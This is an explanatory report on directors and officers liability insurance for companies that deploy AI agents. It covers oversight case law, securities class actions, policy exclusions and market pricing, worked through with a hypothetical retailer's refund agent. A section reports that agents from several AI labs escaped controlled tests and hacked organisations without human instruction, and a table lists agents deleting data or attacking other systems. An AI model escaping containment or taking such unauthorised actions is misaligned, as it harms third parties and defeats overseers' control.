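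Lin and colleagues also used their Canadian data to test the argument that managers without insurance are too cautious. They measured how a company's share price responded in years when it increased its capital spending by at least 5 percent.

The effect of insurance on investment depended on the board's independence. At companies with an above-average share of independent directors, each extra dollar of investment added about 17 cents more to shareholders' wealth with cover worth 10 percent of the company's market value than with no cover, though this gain is only weakly significant. At companies with fewer independent directors, it added about 30 cents less. Cover also seemed to improve investment in competitive industries, but companies with more cover had lower share returns on average.

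Older evidence in favour of insurance is thin. Egger and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Bhagat, Brickley and Coles that found a positive link between insurance and shareholders' wealth, but it covered just 11 companies in New York, according to the loan study.

Evidence from China is mixed. Yuan, Sun and Cao (2016) found that insured Chinese companies were less likely to have a share price crash. But in *Directors’ and Officers’ Liability Insurance, Independent Director Behavior, and Governance Effect*, Jia and Tang (2018) found that insurance made independent directors less diligent. Jia and Tang could observe directors unusually closely because China requires listed companies to publish each independent director's attendance and opinions on major decisions.

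Jia and Tang matched insured companies with similar uninsured ones between 2004 and 2012. Independent directors at the insured companies attended fewer board meetings in person, sent representatives to more of them, and wrote less careful opinions. These directors also tended to be busier, which could mean that insurance let them take on too much work, or that busy directors were more likely to demand insurance. Either way, a retailer's board is less likely to understand its refund agent if its directors send substitutes to meetings.

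### Why countries may differ

Insurance can weaken the threat of lawsuits only where that threat exists. This may explain why Canadian lenders reacted more strongly to insurance cover after Ontario expanded liability. It is also a reason not to apply the Canadian results directly to the United States, where investors sue more often. Gillan and Panasian found that Canadian companies also listed in the United States were more likely to be sued than other Canadian companies.

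Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that companies themselves bring about two-thirds of suits against directors of German public companies, so the directors' deductible applies mainly to disputes between a company and its own managers. Neither the German deductible nor the Canadian measure of Side A cover directly tests the effect of Side C cover, which matters most in American class actions.

The average amount of cover differs too. Kim notes that the median limit was $16 million in both the American data and Core's Canadian data, but the American average was $37 million, against $20.5 million in Canada. A minority of American companies evidently buy very high limits, which Kim suggests they can do partly because they don't have to tell shareholders about them.

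Some of these studies predate China's revised company law, which took effect in July 2024. The law strengthens directors' duties and explicitly endorses the insurance, as The D&O Diary explains. Boards that buy it must tell shareholders the amount, scope and premium rate. Chinese directors may now have more to fear from lawsuits than they did when Jia and Tang's data ended in 2012, and shareholders can more easily see how well insured the directors are.

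### Giving an AI agent more authority

None of these studies measures a decision about an AI agent. They do give a rough idea of how much a company's general appetite for risk might change. Suppose the retailer is worth $1 billion and doubles its cover from $35 million to $70 million, an increase worth 3.5 percent of its value. The Canadian estimates imply that:

- its loan spread would rise by about 0.05 percentage points, or $94,000 a year on a $200 million loan
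- its yearly chance of a restatement would rise by about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 5.5 percent in the Canadian sample.

These effects are too small to suggest that insured managers become reckless. But they are averages across everything a company does, and insurance could matter more for a decision with an immediate benefit and a distant legal risk, such as letting the agent approve refunds of up to $5,000 instead of $500.

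Giving an AI agent more authority doesn't always increase risk. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than tired employees, a manager who fears personal liability might set its limit too low. Another manager with the same fear might set a higher limit and pay for proper checks. Either choice could make the company's share price less volatile, so the measures in the German study can't be used to distinguish good supervision from excessive caution. The Canadian result on investment suggests that insurance is more likely to support a sensible decision when independent directors are paying attention.

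The person who sets an agent's limit may also be someone below board level. Germany's deductible applies to members of the management board, but the head of customer service might raise the limit, and may never have seen the company's D&O policy. Cover for top executives would affect that decision only if the executives set the rules for agents themselves or held someone else accountable for them.

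## Which harms by AI agents lead to claims on directors and officers insurance?

Even serious damage by an AI agent normally leads to a claim on directors and officers insurance only when investors also lose money and blame the managers. The customer, job applicant or business that the agent harms will usually sue the company, and most of those suits fall under other policies.

Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly pays out $5 million in refunds. If investors see this as a one-off, they should value the company at about $5 million less, or 0.5 percent of its $1 billion value. If they instead expect profits to be $5 million lower every year, and they value the company at 20 times its annual profit, its value falls by $100 million, or 10 percent. Even that is less than half the median fall behind securities class actions in the first half of 2026, which was 23 percent according to Cornerstone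 Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026).

Suppose the agent makes the opposite mistake and refuses $5 million of refunds that it should have paid. Customers are $5 million worse off, but the retailer's profits go up and its share price may rise. Investors have nothing to sue over unless the refusals are discovered and lead to fines or lost business.

When investors do lose money, Sides B and C cover a class action, while Side A usually pays to settle a derivative suit. That settlement goes to the company, because the suit is brought on its behalf. In effect, the insurer pays the retailer, minus the lawyers' share, and the managers who neglected the agent pay nothing.

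### What the duty of oversight requires

Lawyers call a claim for breach of the duty of oversight a Caremark claim, after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court. The court said directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that they receive information about legal compliance and business performance. It also set a high bar for liability, requiring "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" (quoted in Irvin, Tucker and colleagues, *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*).

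In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court described two ways directors can fail in their duty of oversight. They can set up no reporting system at all, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. Lawyers call a claim of the second kind a red-flags claim, because it usually alleges that the system produced warnings and the directors did nothing.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the first kind of failure. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, recalled its products in 2015 after contamination linked to three deaths (Sullivan & Cromwell 2019). Its board had no food safety committee (Willkie 2019). Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that a company can comply with food regulations on paper while its board has no way of monitoring safety, so following the regulations did not answer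 the claim. The court let the suit proceed, and the parties settled for $60 million in 2020, before any court decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

Food safety is central to a company that sells ice cream. An AI agent that handles refunds is less obviously central to a retailer, so the retailer's directors could argue that they had no duty to set up board-level reporting on it. Directors of a lender that lets agents approve loans would find that argument much harder to make.

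In January 2023, the ruling in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior managers who run a company day to day. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, McDonald's global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment, and the judge let the claim proceed. An officer's main obligation is to report red flags in their own area to the people above them, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*. This could apply to a head of customer service who sees complaints about the refund agent pile up, if that person is senior enough to count as an officer. It doesn't clearly apply to a more junior manager who sets the agent's limits.

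The judge still dismissed the claim against Fairhurst, because the claims against the McDonald's directors had failed in March 2023 and left a board able to decide whether to sue him, as Duane Morris (2023) reports. A derivative claim belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can bypass the board only if the directors can't judge the matter fairly, for example because they face a serious risk of liability themselves.

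### Why carelessness is not enough

Delaware lets a company's charter, its founding document, protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. The charter can't protect them from damages for disloyalty, and courts treat a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyal. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* applies this distinction to boards adopting AI. Under a charter with this protection, a shareholder who proves only that the retailer's directors were careless about the agent would win no damages from them.

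Officers have less protection. Mayer Brown's *Derivative Suits* notes that a 2022 change to Delaware's law on charters let companies protect some senior officers as well, but that protection does not extend to derivative suits. An officer whose gross carelessness costs the company money can therefore still owe it damages. The shareholder would have to bring a separate claim for gross carelessness, because an oversight claim against an officer also requires bad faith, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight*.

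Bad faith is hard to allege because it depends on what directors knew and intended. Courts presume they acted in good faith, and a shareholder has to rebut that presumption with specific facts before getting full access to the evidence. Shareholders can demand some of the company's records first, but those records may help the directors.

In August 2026, the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder suit against 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. The suit followed an accident in January 2024, when a panel blew off a Boeing plane at about 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never put them back. Eight people had minor injuries, and regulators then found 97 alleged breaches of the rules. The shareholders used Boeing's board reports to argue that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags.

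The judge thought the reports showed a board doing its job. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) quotes the warning that the shareholders' theory could turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". According to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and Weiden), the court now seems to count something as a red flag only if the directors saw it, it made the need to act obvious, it pointed to the kind of misconduct that later caused the harm, and it went beyond the routine risks of the business.

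One of the alleged red flags was about stamping, in which workers certify that they have finished a manufacturing step. For years, the board received reports that workers were not following the stamping rules. Management kept the board informed of its efforts to fix this, which produced no meaningful improvement, and the judge still found that the board did not need to act. By the same reasoning, the retailer's directors would probably be safe if they heard every quarter that the agent was making bad refunds and that management was working on it.

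The ruling gives directors a reason to ask for reports on AI agents, but much less reason to make sure that anything improves. Insurers' lawyers may prefer fewer records, but at Boeing the volume of reporting was the directors' best defence.

Directors have fared worse in other recent cases. In 2025 the same court let a suit proceed against directors of Regions Bank, who had allegedly put off ending an illegal practice for a year and a half so that the bank could find a way to replace the revenue. Bonadurer describes another 2025 ruling, in which claims over drug safety compliance at Teligent mostly survived. An earlier suit over two fatal Boeing crashes ended in 2021 in one of the largest derivative settlements ever, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Yim and colleagues think the latest Boeing ruling is narrower than these cases, but they point out that Boeing's board had spent years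 overhauling safety and that the accident hurt few people.

Regions Bank suggests that an AI agent could cause the most trouble for directors when they know it is breaking the law and let it continue. If a board learns that its hiring agent is breaking discrimination law and keeps it running for another year because it saves money, shareholders have specific facts that point to bad faith. Directors' wide freedom to take business risks does not include choosing to break the law.

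Irvin and colleagues suggest that directors could also be liable for relying on a "black box", an AI system whose workings nobody at the company understands, because a court might decide that the board had no real information system. This looks unlikely after the Boeing ruling, because a board can get useful reports on an agent's errors without understanding the model inside it. Irvin and colleagues also expect red-flags claims to become easier as the public learns more about AI's risks, but a news story about another company's agent is not the specific warning that the Boeing ruling requires.

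### How an incident becomes a securities class action

Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, investors who bring a class action have to show that the company made a misleading statement about something important, either knowingly or with extreme recklessness. They also have to show that the statement distorted the price at which they bought shares, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They don't have to prove that anyone failed to supervise the agent.

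Suppose the retailer's annual report says that an employee reviews every refund above $500. In March, to clear a backlog, the head of customer service lets the agent approve refunds of up to $5,000 without review, and tells the finance chief. The retailer repeats the claim about reviews in its next two quarterly reports. In October, it admits that the reviews had stopped and that it had overstated its profits, and its shares fall 10 percent. Anyone who bought shares after the first false quarterly report and still held them in October may have a claim.

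Boeing again shows the difference between the two kinds of suit. A federal court had allowed investors to sue over the company's statements about its commitment to safety, but the oversight suit in Delaware over the same accident failed. The Delaware judge explained that the federal case was about what Boeing had disclosed about its oversight, not the oversight itself. In the summer of 2026, however, an appeals court ruled that the investors could not sue as a class because they had no adequate method for calculating everyone's losses.

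### Five harms and the policies that might pay

The table shows the most likely route to a claim for a listed American company. In any real case, the answer would depend on the wording of the company's policies.

| What the agent does | Victim | Likely claim | Policy most likely to pay first | What would bring in the D&O insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes business data | The company, and customers whose orders it loses | The company's own claim for recovery costs and lost sales | Cyber | The shares fall, and the company had overstated its backups or access controls |
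| Promises a customer a false refund | The customer | Misrepresentation or breach of contract | None for a single small refund; professional liability if thousands of customers sue together | The cost is large enough to make published profits wrong |
| Screens job applicants unlawfully | Rejected applicants | Discrimination | Employment practices | Managers knew about the problem and kept using the agent, or the company had misled investors about it |
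| Attacks another company's systems | The other company and its customers | Negligence or unauthorised access | Cyber or technology liability | The shares fall after misleading statements about security, or regulators pursue managers personally |
| Contributes to a death | The dead person and their family | Wrongful death | General or product liability | Shareholders allege that the board had no system for hearing about safety |

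An oversight suit is most plausible in the last three cases, because they can involve broken laws or danger to life. Lost data and bad refunds look more like ordinary business risks, which courts leave to directors. Such losses could still lead to a class action if the company had misled investors.

A death can lead to large claims under two policies. The family's suit goes to the general liability insurer, because directors and officers policies exclude claims for injuries. A shareholder suit over the company's losses, like the one that followed the contamination at Blue Bell, can lead to a claim under the directors and officers policy. Buyers' advisers try to keep the injury exclusion narrow, because a broad one might also remove cover for a shareholder suit that follows a death.

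The cyber policy may not pay either. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that these policies usually cover costs such as ransom payments, lost business and system recovery. But Lawrence Fine, who leads management liability coverage at the broker WTW, told Davis (*AI oversight creates fresh governance pressure for directors and officers*) that many of them pay only after particular events, such as a security breach or improper collection of data. An agent that deletes a database with a password the company gave it has not broken in, so such a policy may not pay. If no other policy pays, the whole loss comes out of the company's profits, which makes a fall in the share price more likely and can therefore increase the D&O insurer's risk.

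Standard directors and officers (D&O) policies also generally don't cover many regulatory fines, according to Fine, who considers this the main gap for companies subject to the European Union's AI Act. If a regulator fined the retailer over its hiring agent, the retailer would probably pay the fine itself, but its D&O insurer might still have to defend a shareholder suit blaming the managers for the fine.

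### The agents that escaped their tests

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their agents had escaped controlled tests and carried out cyberattacks without direct human instruction. Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026) reports that Meta made its disclosure a day after launching Muse Code, a rival to OpenAI's and Anthropic's products.

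Rooprai and Saini write that none of these incidents caused reported damage, so the organisations attacked had little to claim for. The incidents also happened during developers' own tests, where an agent may have more freedom than a retailer would give it. But insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies. One open question is whether an AI system acting on its own counts as an attacker under wording written for human hackers.

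If a deploying company's agent did the same thing and caused serious damage, the victim might sue both that company and the model's developer. Either company's D&O insurer might also have to pay, depending largely on how investors reacted and what the company had told them. A second attack would be much riskier for the directors than the first, because the first would have given them the kind of specific warning that was missing at Boeing.

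### The suits so far

Investors filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in the United States in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research. Only four of the 2025 suits came in the second half of that year (*Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*).

Few of these suits concern a company's use of AI. The count includes suits against companies that build AI models, make chips or run data centres. Cornerstone classified only one suit in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026 as purely about the use of AI to improve existing products. One more in 2026 involved both the use and the development of AI. Even these suits could be about exaggerated claims, since the category doesn't require that any system failed.

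Fine told Davis in 2026 that he had not yet seen cases arising from the improper use of AI or from malfunctions with dangerous or expensive results. Many early disputes were about "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do or how much they use it. More recent suits have also accused companies of hiding AI's risks. Fine expects suits over real failures to follow as companies rely more on automated systems.

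Some trade reports overstate how many suits allege AI washing. PropertyCasualty360 counts at least 12 to 14 in the first half of 2025, but Cornerstone found only 12 AI-related suits of any kind in that period. The term now seems to cover almost any securities suit that mentions AI.

The 15 suits in early 2026 made up 13 percent of securities class actions, excluding those about mergers, but 73 percent of the fall in market value that Cornerstone measures when bad news comes out. A few very large companies dominate such totals, so the figures don't imply that a suit against a typical company deploying AI agents would be this large. The fall also isn't a measure of what investors can recover, because part of it may be unrelated to the alleged fraud.

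Little is known yet about outcomes. Fine cites a review by Willis, part of WTW, which found that the early AI suits were moving through the courts much like other securities suits. Most AI suits filed in 2026 are too recent to have settled or reached a judgment.

Derivative suits about AI have so far concerned how companies develop it:

- A shareholder has accused Alphabet's board of ignoring warnings that the company was unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.
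- Apple's directors and executives face a similar claim over copyrighted training material, which Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes.
- A Delaware judge dismissed a suit against a telecommunications company's board over its parent's alleged plan to centralise customer data to train AI, Law360 (2024) reported. The shareholder had failed to show that there was no point in asking the board to act.

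The first two suits accuse managers of knowingly breaking the law, the kind of claim that Delaware judges take most seriously. No shareholder seems to have brought a derivative suit over a deployed agent's conduct. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk (*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). PropertyCasualty360 says suits over AI washing often lead to derivative claims about AI oversight, so the first ruling may well come from a case in which the agent did nothing wrong.

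### Harm that never reaches this insurance

The best available precedent is cybersecurity, where companies have suffered operational failures for decades. Cornerstone counted only 13 federal securities class actions over data breaches and security flaws from 2022 to 2025, and none in the first half of 2026. If AI agents' failures follow the same pattern, very few will lead to a claim by investors. The pattern might not hold, because an agent's mistakes can directly affect a company's sales and profits, which the theft of customer records usually doesn't.

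Other kinds of AI dispute are much more common. The consulting firm J.S. Held tracks 468 of them, including 115 filed in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *J.S. Held Adds 42 AI Disputes as Scrutiny Extends to Corporate Oversight* (2026). That count isn't directly comparable with Cornerstone's, and it leaves out victims who never sued. A customer who loses a $60 refund will probably complain rather than sue. An applicant whom an agent rejects unlawfully may never learn that an agent was involved. A family-owned retailer could run the same agent, but it has no publicly traded shares whose price could fall.

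Even a D&O insurer that priced its claims correctly would have no reason to charge for most of this harm, but it would care how the company describes its agent. The retailer can make its statement about reviewing every refund above $500 true by paying people to review them, or it can delete the statement, which costs nothing and leaves the agent unchanged. Silence is not generally fraud under federal securities law unless it makes something else the company said misleading. Fine similarly tells companies that "the disclosure risk is distinct from the substantive risk" of what they do with AI.

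The retailer could replace the sentence with a warning that its AI systems may make mistakes. In May 2026 a federal appeals court considered a similar warning from the clothing chain Gap, which investors accused of misleading them about demand for its plus-size range. The court accepted that warning about a possible problem can mislead investors if the problem has already happened. But it dismissed the suit because misjudging demand is a risk clothing retailers always face. If mistakes by agents become equally familiar, a vague warning about them will give companies more protection. It would still be risky for a company to describe a specific failure it already knows about, such as two quarters of unreviewed refunds, as a mere possibility.

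Companies can't always substitute careful wording for careful deployment. Wording can't protect a company whose published profits are wrong, so the retailer still needs checks that catch bad refunds before they reach its accounts. Some companies also can't stay silent about how they control their agents, because investors or large customers insist on knowing. Once a company has described a control in detail, disclosure law gives it a good reason to keep that control working. This incentive is weakest for a company that nobody asks about its controls and whose agents mainly harm people outside it.

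## How directors and officers insurers treat AI when they sell and renew policies

Many directors and officers policies still don't mention AI, according to two senior Gallagher brokers who spoke in May 2026 (Snape, *Are AI exclusions in D&O becoming inevitable?*). These policies provide silent AI cover, meaning the insurer would have to pay for a suit over the retailer's refund agent because nothing in the policy excludes it. Coverage usually depends on the kind of claim, not the technology behind it, according to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick. A suit over false accounts is a securities claim whether an employee or an agent approved the bad refunds.

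A policy that doesn't mention AI may still exclude some claims arising from its use. Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh point out in *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* that directors and officers policies routinely exclude claims related to professional services. If a consulting firm's AI agent gave clients bad advice and the firm's share price fell, the insurer might use that exclusion to refuse to cover a suit by investors as well as one by clients.

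Affirmative AI cover, which names AI-related losses and promises to pay for them, is still uncommon. Fenwick warns that listing losses may limit cover to those listed, which could leave the buyer worse off than a policy that doesn't mention AI. In The D&O Diary's *Industry Survey Results* (2026), produced with the insurer Allianz, 56 percent of 250 respondents thought D&O policies needed amending for AI and 44 percent did not.

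An insurer that provides silent cover already has money at stake in how its customers run their AI agents. It can respond by asking customers about their agents and setting premiums based on the answers, or by excluding AI from the policy.

### What underwriters ask about AI

Underwriters pay most attention to what companies tell investors about AI. The broker Lockton reports in *Executive Risk* that they study how companies describe their AI use in securities filings, because inflated claims about savings could lead to a suit. Gallagher's Jennifer Sharkey told Snape that underwriters mainly want to see that companies are not "overly aggressive with their AI disclosures". This focus matches the suits investors have brought so far. The retailer's underwriter is therefore more likely to read the company's published statement about reviewing refunds than to ask for proof that anyone reviews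 them.

Accounts differ on how widely insurers use AI questionnaires. PropertyCasualty360's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that insurers are adding them to renewal applications to ask about board committees, reporting and scenario planning, and that some insurers require audits. Sharkey said insurers had considered such questionnaires but largely resisted them. Both accounts could be right if a few insurers use a form and the rest raise AI at the annual meeting. The questions may also be getting harder. In December, Snape's *Could AI lawsuits expose D&O's pricing problem?* (2026) reported a warning from Nelson Kefauver of the insurer Intact Specialty that brokers face tougher questions about governance.

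The fullest list of what insurers want is in *A Practical Guide to Managing AI-Related Directors & Officers Liability* (Levine and Fradin, 2025), which draws on discussions with AXA, Munich Re and other insurers. Levine represents policyholders, and Fradin runs a company that sells software for tracking AI use, so both gain if companies think insurers are demanding. The last column applies their list to the retailer.

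| Subject | What insurers want to see | What the retailer could show |
|---|---|---|
| Board reporting | A board-level body with authority over AI and regular reports to it | Minutes of a quarterly report on refunds |
| Inventory | A complete, current list of AI tools and how data moves through them | An entry for the agent and the systems it can reach |
| Written policies | Rules on use, data handling and tolerance for risk | A rule that an employee approves refunds above $500 |
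| Controls | Assessment before deployment, monitoring of use and regular audits | Test results and approval logs |

A company could supply most of this without knowing how often its agent is wrong. In *AI and Policy Wordings*, Hopkins (2026), a lawyer, suggested questions that bear more directly on errors to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market. They include who checks an AI system's output, what qualifies them to do it and what training users receive. But these were only suggestions, and others, such as whether clients have consented to the use of their data, seem better suited to law or accounting firms. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* quotes a commentator, Bretschneider, who expects directors and officers insurers to start asking how companies validate AI results, which implies that most were not yet doing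 so.

### Do the answers change the price?

No insurer or broker seems to have published a figure for how much a good answer about AI lowers a company's premium. In The D&O Diary's survey, 91 percent of insurers but only 59 percent of brokers agreed that a lack of transparency about AI should count against a company. Those are opinions about what should happen. Brokers negotiate for the buyer, so an underwriter who tried to charge more for a vague answer could expect them to object. Allianz's Dan Holloway predicted that documented policies and oversight "will become" more important signs of a good risk.

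There is little sign that AI has raised D&O premiums across the market as a whole, although PropertyCasualty360's *AI risks and D&O insurance* (2026) lists higher premiums among insurers' responses to AI. Gallagher's *Mid-Year D&O State of the Market 2026* (2026), written for financial firms, reported in September that insurers were focusing more on AI disclosures, along with insolvency, cyber governance and other concerns, but that this had not materially changed competition in the market.

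Average price changes could hide differences between companies. Risk & Insurance's *Primary D&O Pricing Firms Up at Midyear* (2026) gives figures from the broker Aon for American public companies that renewed their primary policy with the same limit and retention in the second quarter. The price fell for 25 percent of them, by an average of 5.7 percent, and rose for 28 percent, by an average of 7.4 percent. AI may have been one of the reasons, but the figures don't show whether it was.

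They do give an idea of how much a company can usually gain at one renewal. If good answers about its agent moved the retailer from the average increase to the average decrease, it would save about $183,000 a year on a $1.4 million premium. The better refund checks described earlier cost $500,000 a year and needed a premium cut of at least $400,000 to be worthwhile. Several good renewals in a row could add up to that, but only if the insurer kept rewarding the same checks.

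The answers may matter more when there is a claim. Levine warns that an application describes a company on one day, and that an insurer may later allege that the company misrepresented its use of AI and try to rescind the policy, treating it as if it had never existed. Suppose the retailer truthfully writes in January that employees review every refund above $500, then stops the reviews in March. Levine says there is generally no duty to update an application, but recommends keeping records that prove what was true at the time. This gives the retailer a reason to date its records carefully, but not to keep reviewing refunds.

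### The "absolute" exclusion, clause by clause

The American insurer W. R. Berkley has added what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion to its directors and officers, professional liability and fiduciary policies, according to the lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan. Hopkins showed the Lloyd's forum a specimen that matches the published extracts from Berkley's form almost word for word. The specimen removes cover for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the matters in this table.

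| What the exclusion lists | An example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Any use, deployment or development of AI, by anyone | The agent's bad refunds lead to a shareholder suit |
| Creating or distributing content with AI | An AI tool drafts a misleading press release |
| Failing to detect AI content made by someone else | A faked video call persuades the finance team to send money to a thief |
| Inadequate AI policies, practices or training | Nobody has told staff to read the agent's logs |
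| Breach of any legal duty concerning AI | A derivative suit says the board failed to oversee the agent |
| Any product or service that incorporates AI | The retailer's accounting software has a faulty AI feature |
| Promises made by a chatbot | The agent offers thousands of customers refunds they aren't owed |
| Statements about the company's use of AI, its AI plans or the threats AI poses to it | The annual report says employees check the agent's larger refunds |
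| Breach of any law regulating AI or disclosures about it | The hiring agent breaks a state's AI law |
| Any demand or legal requirement to investigate or respond to AI risks | A regulator orders a review of the agent |

Together, the clauses on legal duties and on statements would exclude coverage for the two kinds of shareholder suit that a failing agent is most likely to cause. Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026) also interprets "absolute" wording as excluding coverage for claims that a board failed to oversee AI.

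An exclusion of claims "arising out of" something is broader than an exclusion of claims "for" it. PLUS (2026), a professional society for liability insurers and brokers, illustrates this with the injury exclusion. A policy that excludes claims "for" injury still covers a suit over alleged mismanagement that led to someone getting hurt, but a policy that excludes claims "arising out of" injury does not. By the same logic, an exclusion of claims "for" the use of AI might leave the retailer covered when investors sue over false accounts, even though the agent caused the error.

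The exclusion also applies to "alleged" use of AI, so an accusation is enough to trigger it. The insurer could refuse to pay for lawyers from the first day, even for a manager who turns out to have done nothing wrong. The fraud exclusion is far weaker because it usually requires a final judgment, so it almost never keeps an insurer from paying for a settlement.

The specimen's definition of AI is also very wide, covering any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A spam filter or a sales forecasting tool might qualify. The European Union's AI Act uses similar words, but also mentions autonomy and the ability to adapt after deployment. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* predicts disputes, partly because the brokers, claims handlers and judges who have to apply the definition are not AI specialists.

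Some insurers use a version of the exclusion that applies only to the policyholder's use of generative AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one. It would not apply to a criminal's faked video call, but it would probably apply to the refund agent, since most such agents run on generative models. It excludes claims "in any way involving" that use, which is at least as broad as Berkley's phrase. Levine and Fradin describe a company that drafts a securities filing in Microsoft Word and accepts a grammar suggestion from its AI. If investors sue over the filing, an insurer with a generative AI exclusion might deny the claim. Levine and Fradin advise buyers to ask for a precise definition and an exception for AI built into ordinary office software.

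### How common the exclusions are

Insurers do not seem to use these exclusions much in directors and officers policies, though lawyers have written a great deal about them. The Gallagher brokers said insurers had not added broad AI exclusions to these policies. Intelligent Insurer's *D&O market holds off on AI exclusions, but silent coverage gaps loom* (July 2026) reported that a panel run by the broker Willis likewise called explicit exclusions rare.

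Fenwick, by contrast, writes that several insurers have introduced absolute exclusions in this and related lines. Both accounts can be true, because an insurer can have an exclusion ready but seldom add it to a policy. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* reports that AIG and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators to approve forms with broad AI exclusions, and notes that approval doesn't mean an insurer will use them. The brokers' evidence is the better guide to how common the exclusions are, since brokers see the policies that companies buy. But nobody seems to have published a count, and Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow cover quietly by changing definitions elsewhere in the policy.

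A buyer offered a policy with an AI exclusion can often avoid it. Fehling and colleagues call current exclusions "relatively easy to bypass" because they are not yet standard, so a broker can ask for the clause to be removed or move the company to an insurer that doesn't use it. Dubose and Van Houten add that success depends on the broker's relationship with the underwriter and on how much the insurer values the customer. A large listed retailer should therefore do better than a small company. This may not last, as Gallagher's Eileen Yuen expects insurers to add exclusions eventually in response to losses, as they did with cyber risks.

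General liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage, has moved further toward excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. A few insurers were starting to adopt them by April, a Gallagher broker said in Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (2026). By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described AI exclusions as spreading through general and professional liability policies.

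A standard form makes it easy for many insurers to adopt the same exclusion, whereas directors and officers insurers each write their own wording, which gives buyers more room to shop around. ISO's exclusion removes coverage for the victim's claim, while Berkley's removes coverage for the investors' claim and is not limited to generative AI. If a company had both exclusions and its AI agent contributed to a death, it could face suits from the family and its shareholders with no insurance for either.

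### Why customers can refuse an insurer's demands

The price of directors and officers insurance has roughly levelled off after falling for years, according to Aon's figures for primary policies that renewed on the same terms. The figures for the earlier quarters come from Aon (2025) and Aon (2026).

| Quarter | Price fell | No change | Price rose | Stayed with the same primary insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
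| Third quarter of 2025 | 36% | 44% | 19% | 97.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27% | 42% | 31% | 96% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 25% | 47% | 28% | 96% |

The average price of directors and officers cover was 0.6 percent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This was the first increase in 16 quarters, and the median change was zero. Aon's overall index, which also reflects which companies renewed and how much cover they bought, fell to 1.04. That puts the price of cover only 4 percent above its 2001 level.

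Other sources describe a slightly weaker market for insurers. Lockton expected prices for public companies to stay flat or fall by up to 5 percent over the following quarter. Sine (2026), in *Most D&O insurance rates flat or lower*, cites a survey of more than 250 public companies in which 30 percent reported that their prices had fallen by between 10 and 30 percent. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Public D&O claims are rising as the market keeps softening* that premiums were still falling, even though the number of claims was growing.

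Prices are low because insurers want to sell more of this cover than companies want to buy. Lockton says the supply is abundant and that a buyer can replace insurers at any layer of its coverage, though perhaps with less reliable ones.

Plentiful capacity makes it harder for an insurer to impose conditions, because any condition that costs the customer money works like a price increase. If an insurer required the retailer to run the $500,000 refund checks, a $1.4 million premium would in effect rise by 36 percent, compared with an average increase of 7.4 percent among policies whose premiums rose. A rival could win the retailer by not requiring the checks. Customers rarely have to switch insurers to avoid such a condition, because their current insurer also knows that a rival could win them, so a 96 percent renewal rate is consistent with insurers having very little bargaining power.

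Competition is also strongest for the layers where an insurer's demand would do the most good. Lockton reports that fewer insurers want to sell the middle layers of the tower, where they think prices are too low, so more of them compete for the primary and lower excess layers. Excess insurers usually follow the primary insurer's terms, so if the primary insurer doesn't require anyone to check the refunds, they are unlikely to require it either.

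Low prices also leave insurers little money for supervision. Howden's *Directors' & Officers' (D&O) insurance trends 2026* says strong competition prevents insurers from raising prices, so they are reviewing their costs. Hiring people who understand AI agents would then be hard to justify. Matthew Kerman of Lowenstein Sandler says many clients are spending their premium savings on higher limits. The Canadian studies linked more cover with slightly more risk-taking.

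This could change if enough insurers lose money and leave. One underwriter in Woodruff Sawyer's *Underwriters Weigh In Survey* compared the market to Wile E. Coyote, who has run off the cliff but not yet fallen. If that fall came, the remaining insurers would have the power to demand better supervision of agents, or to insist on an AI exclusion, which is much cheaper for them.
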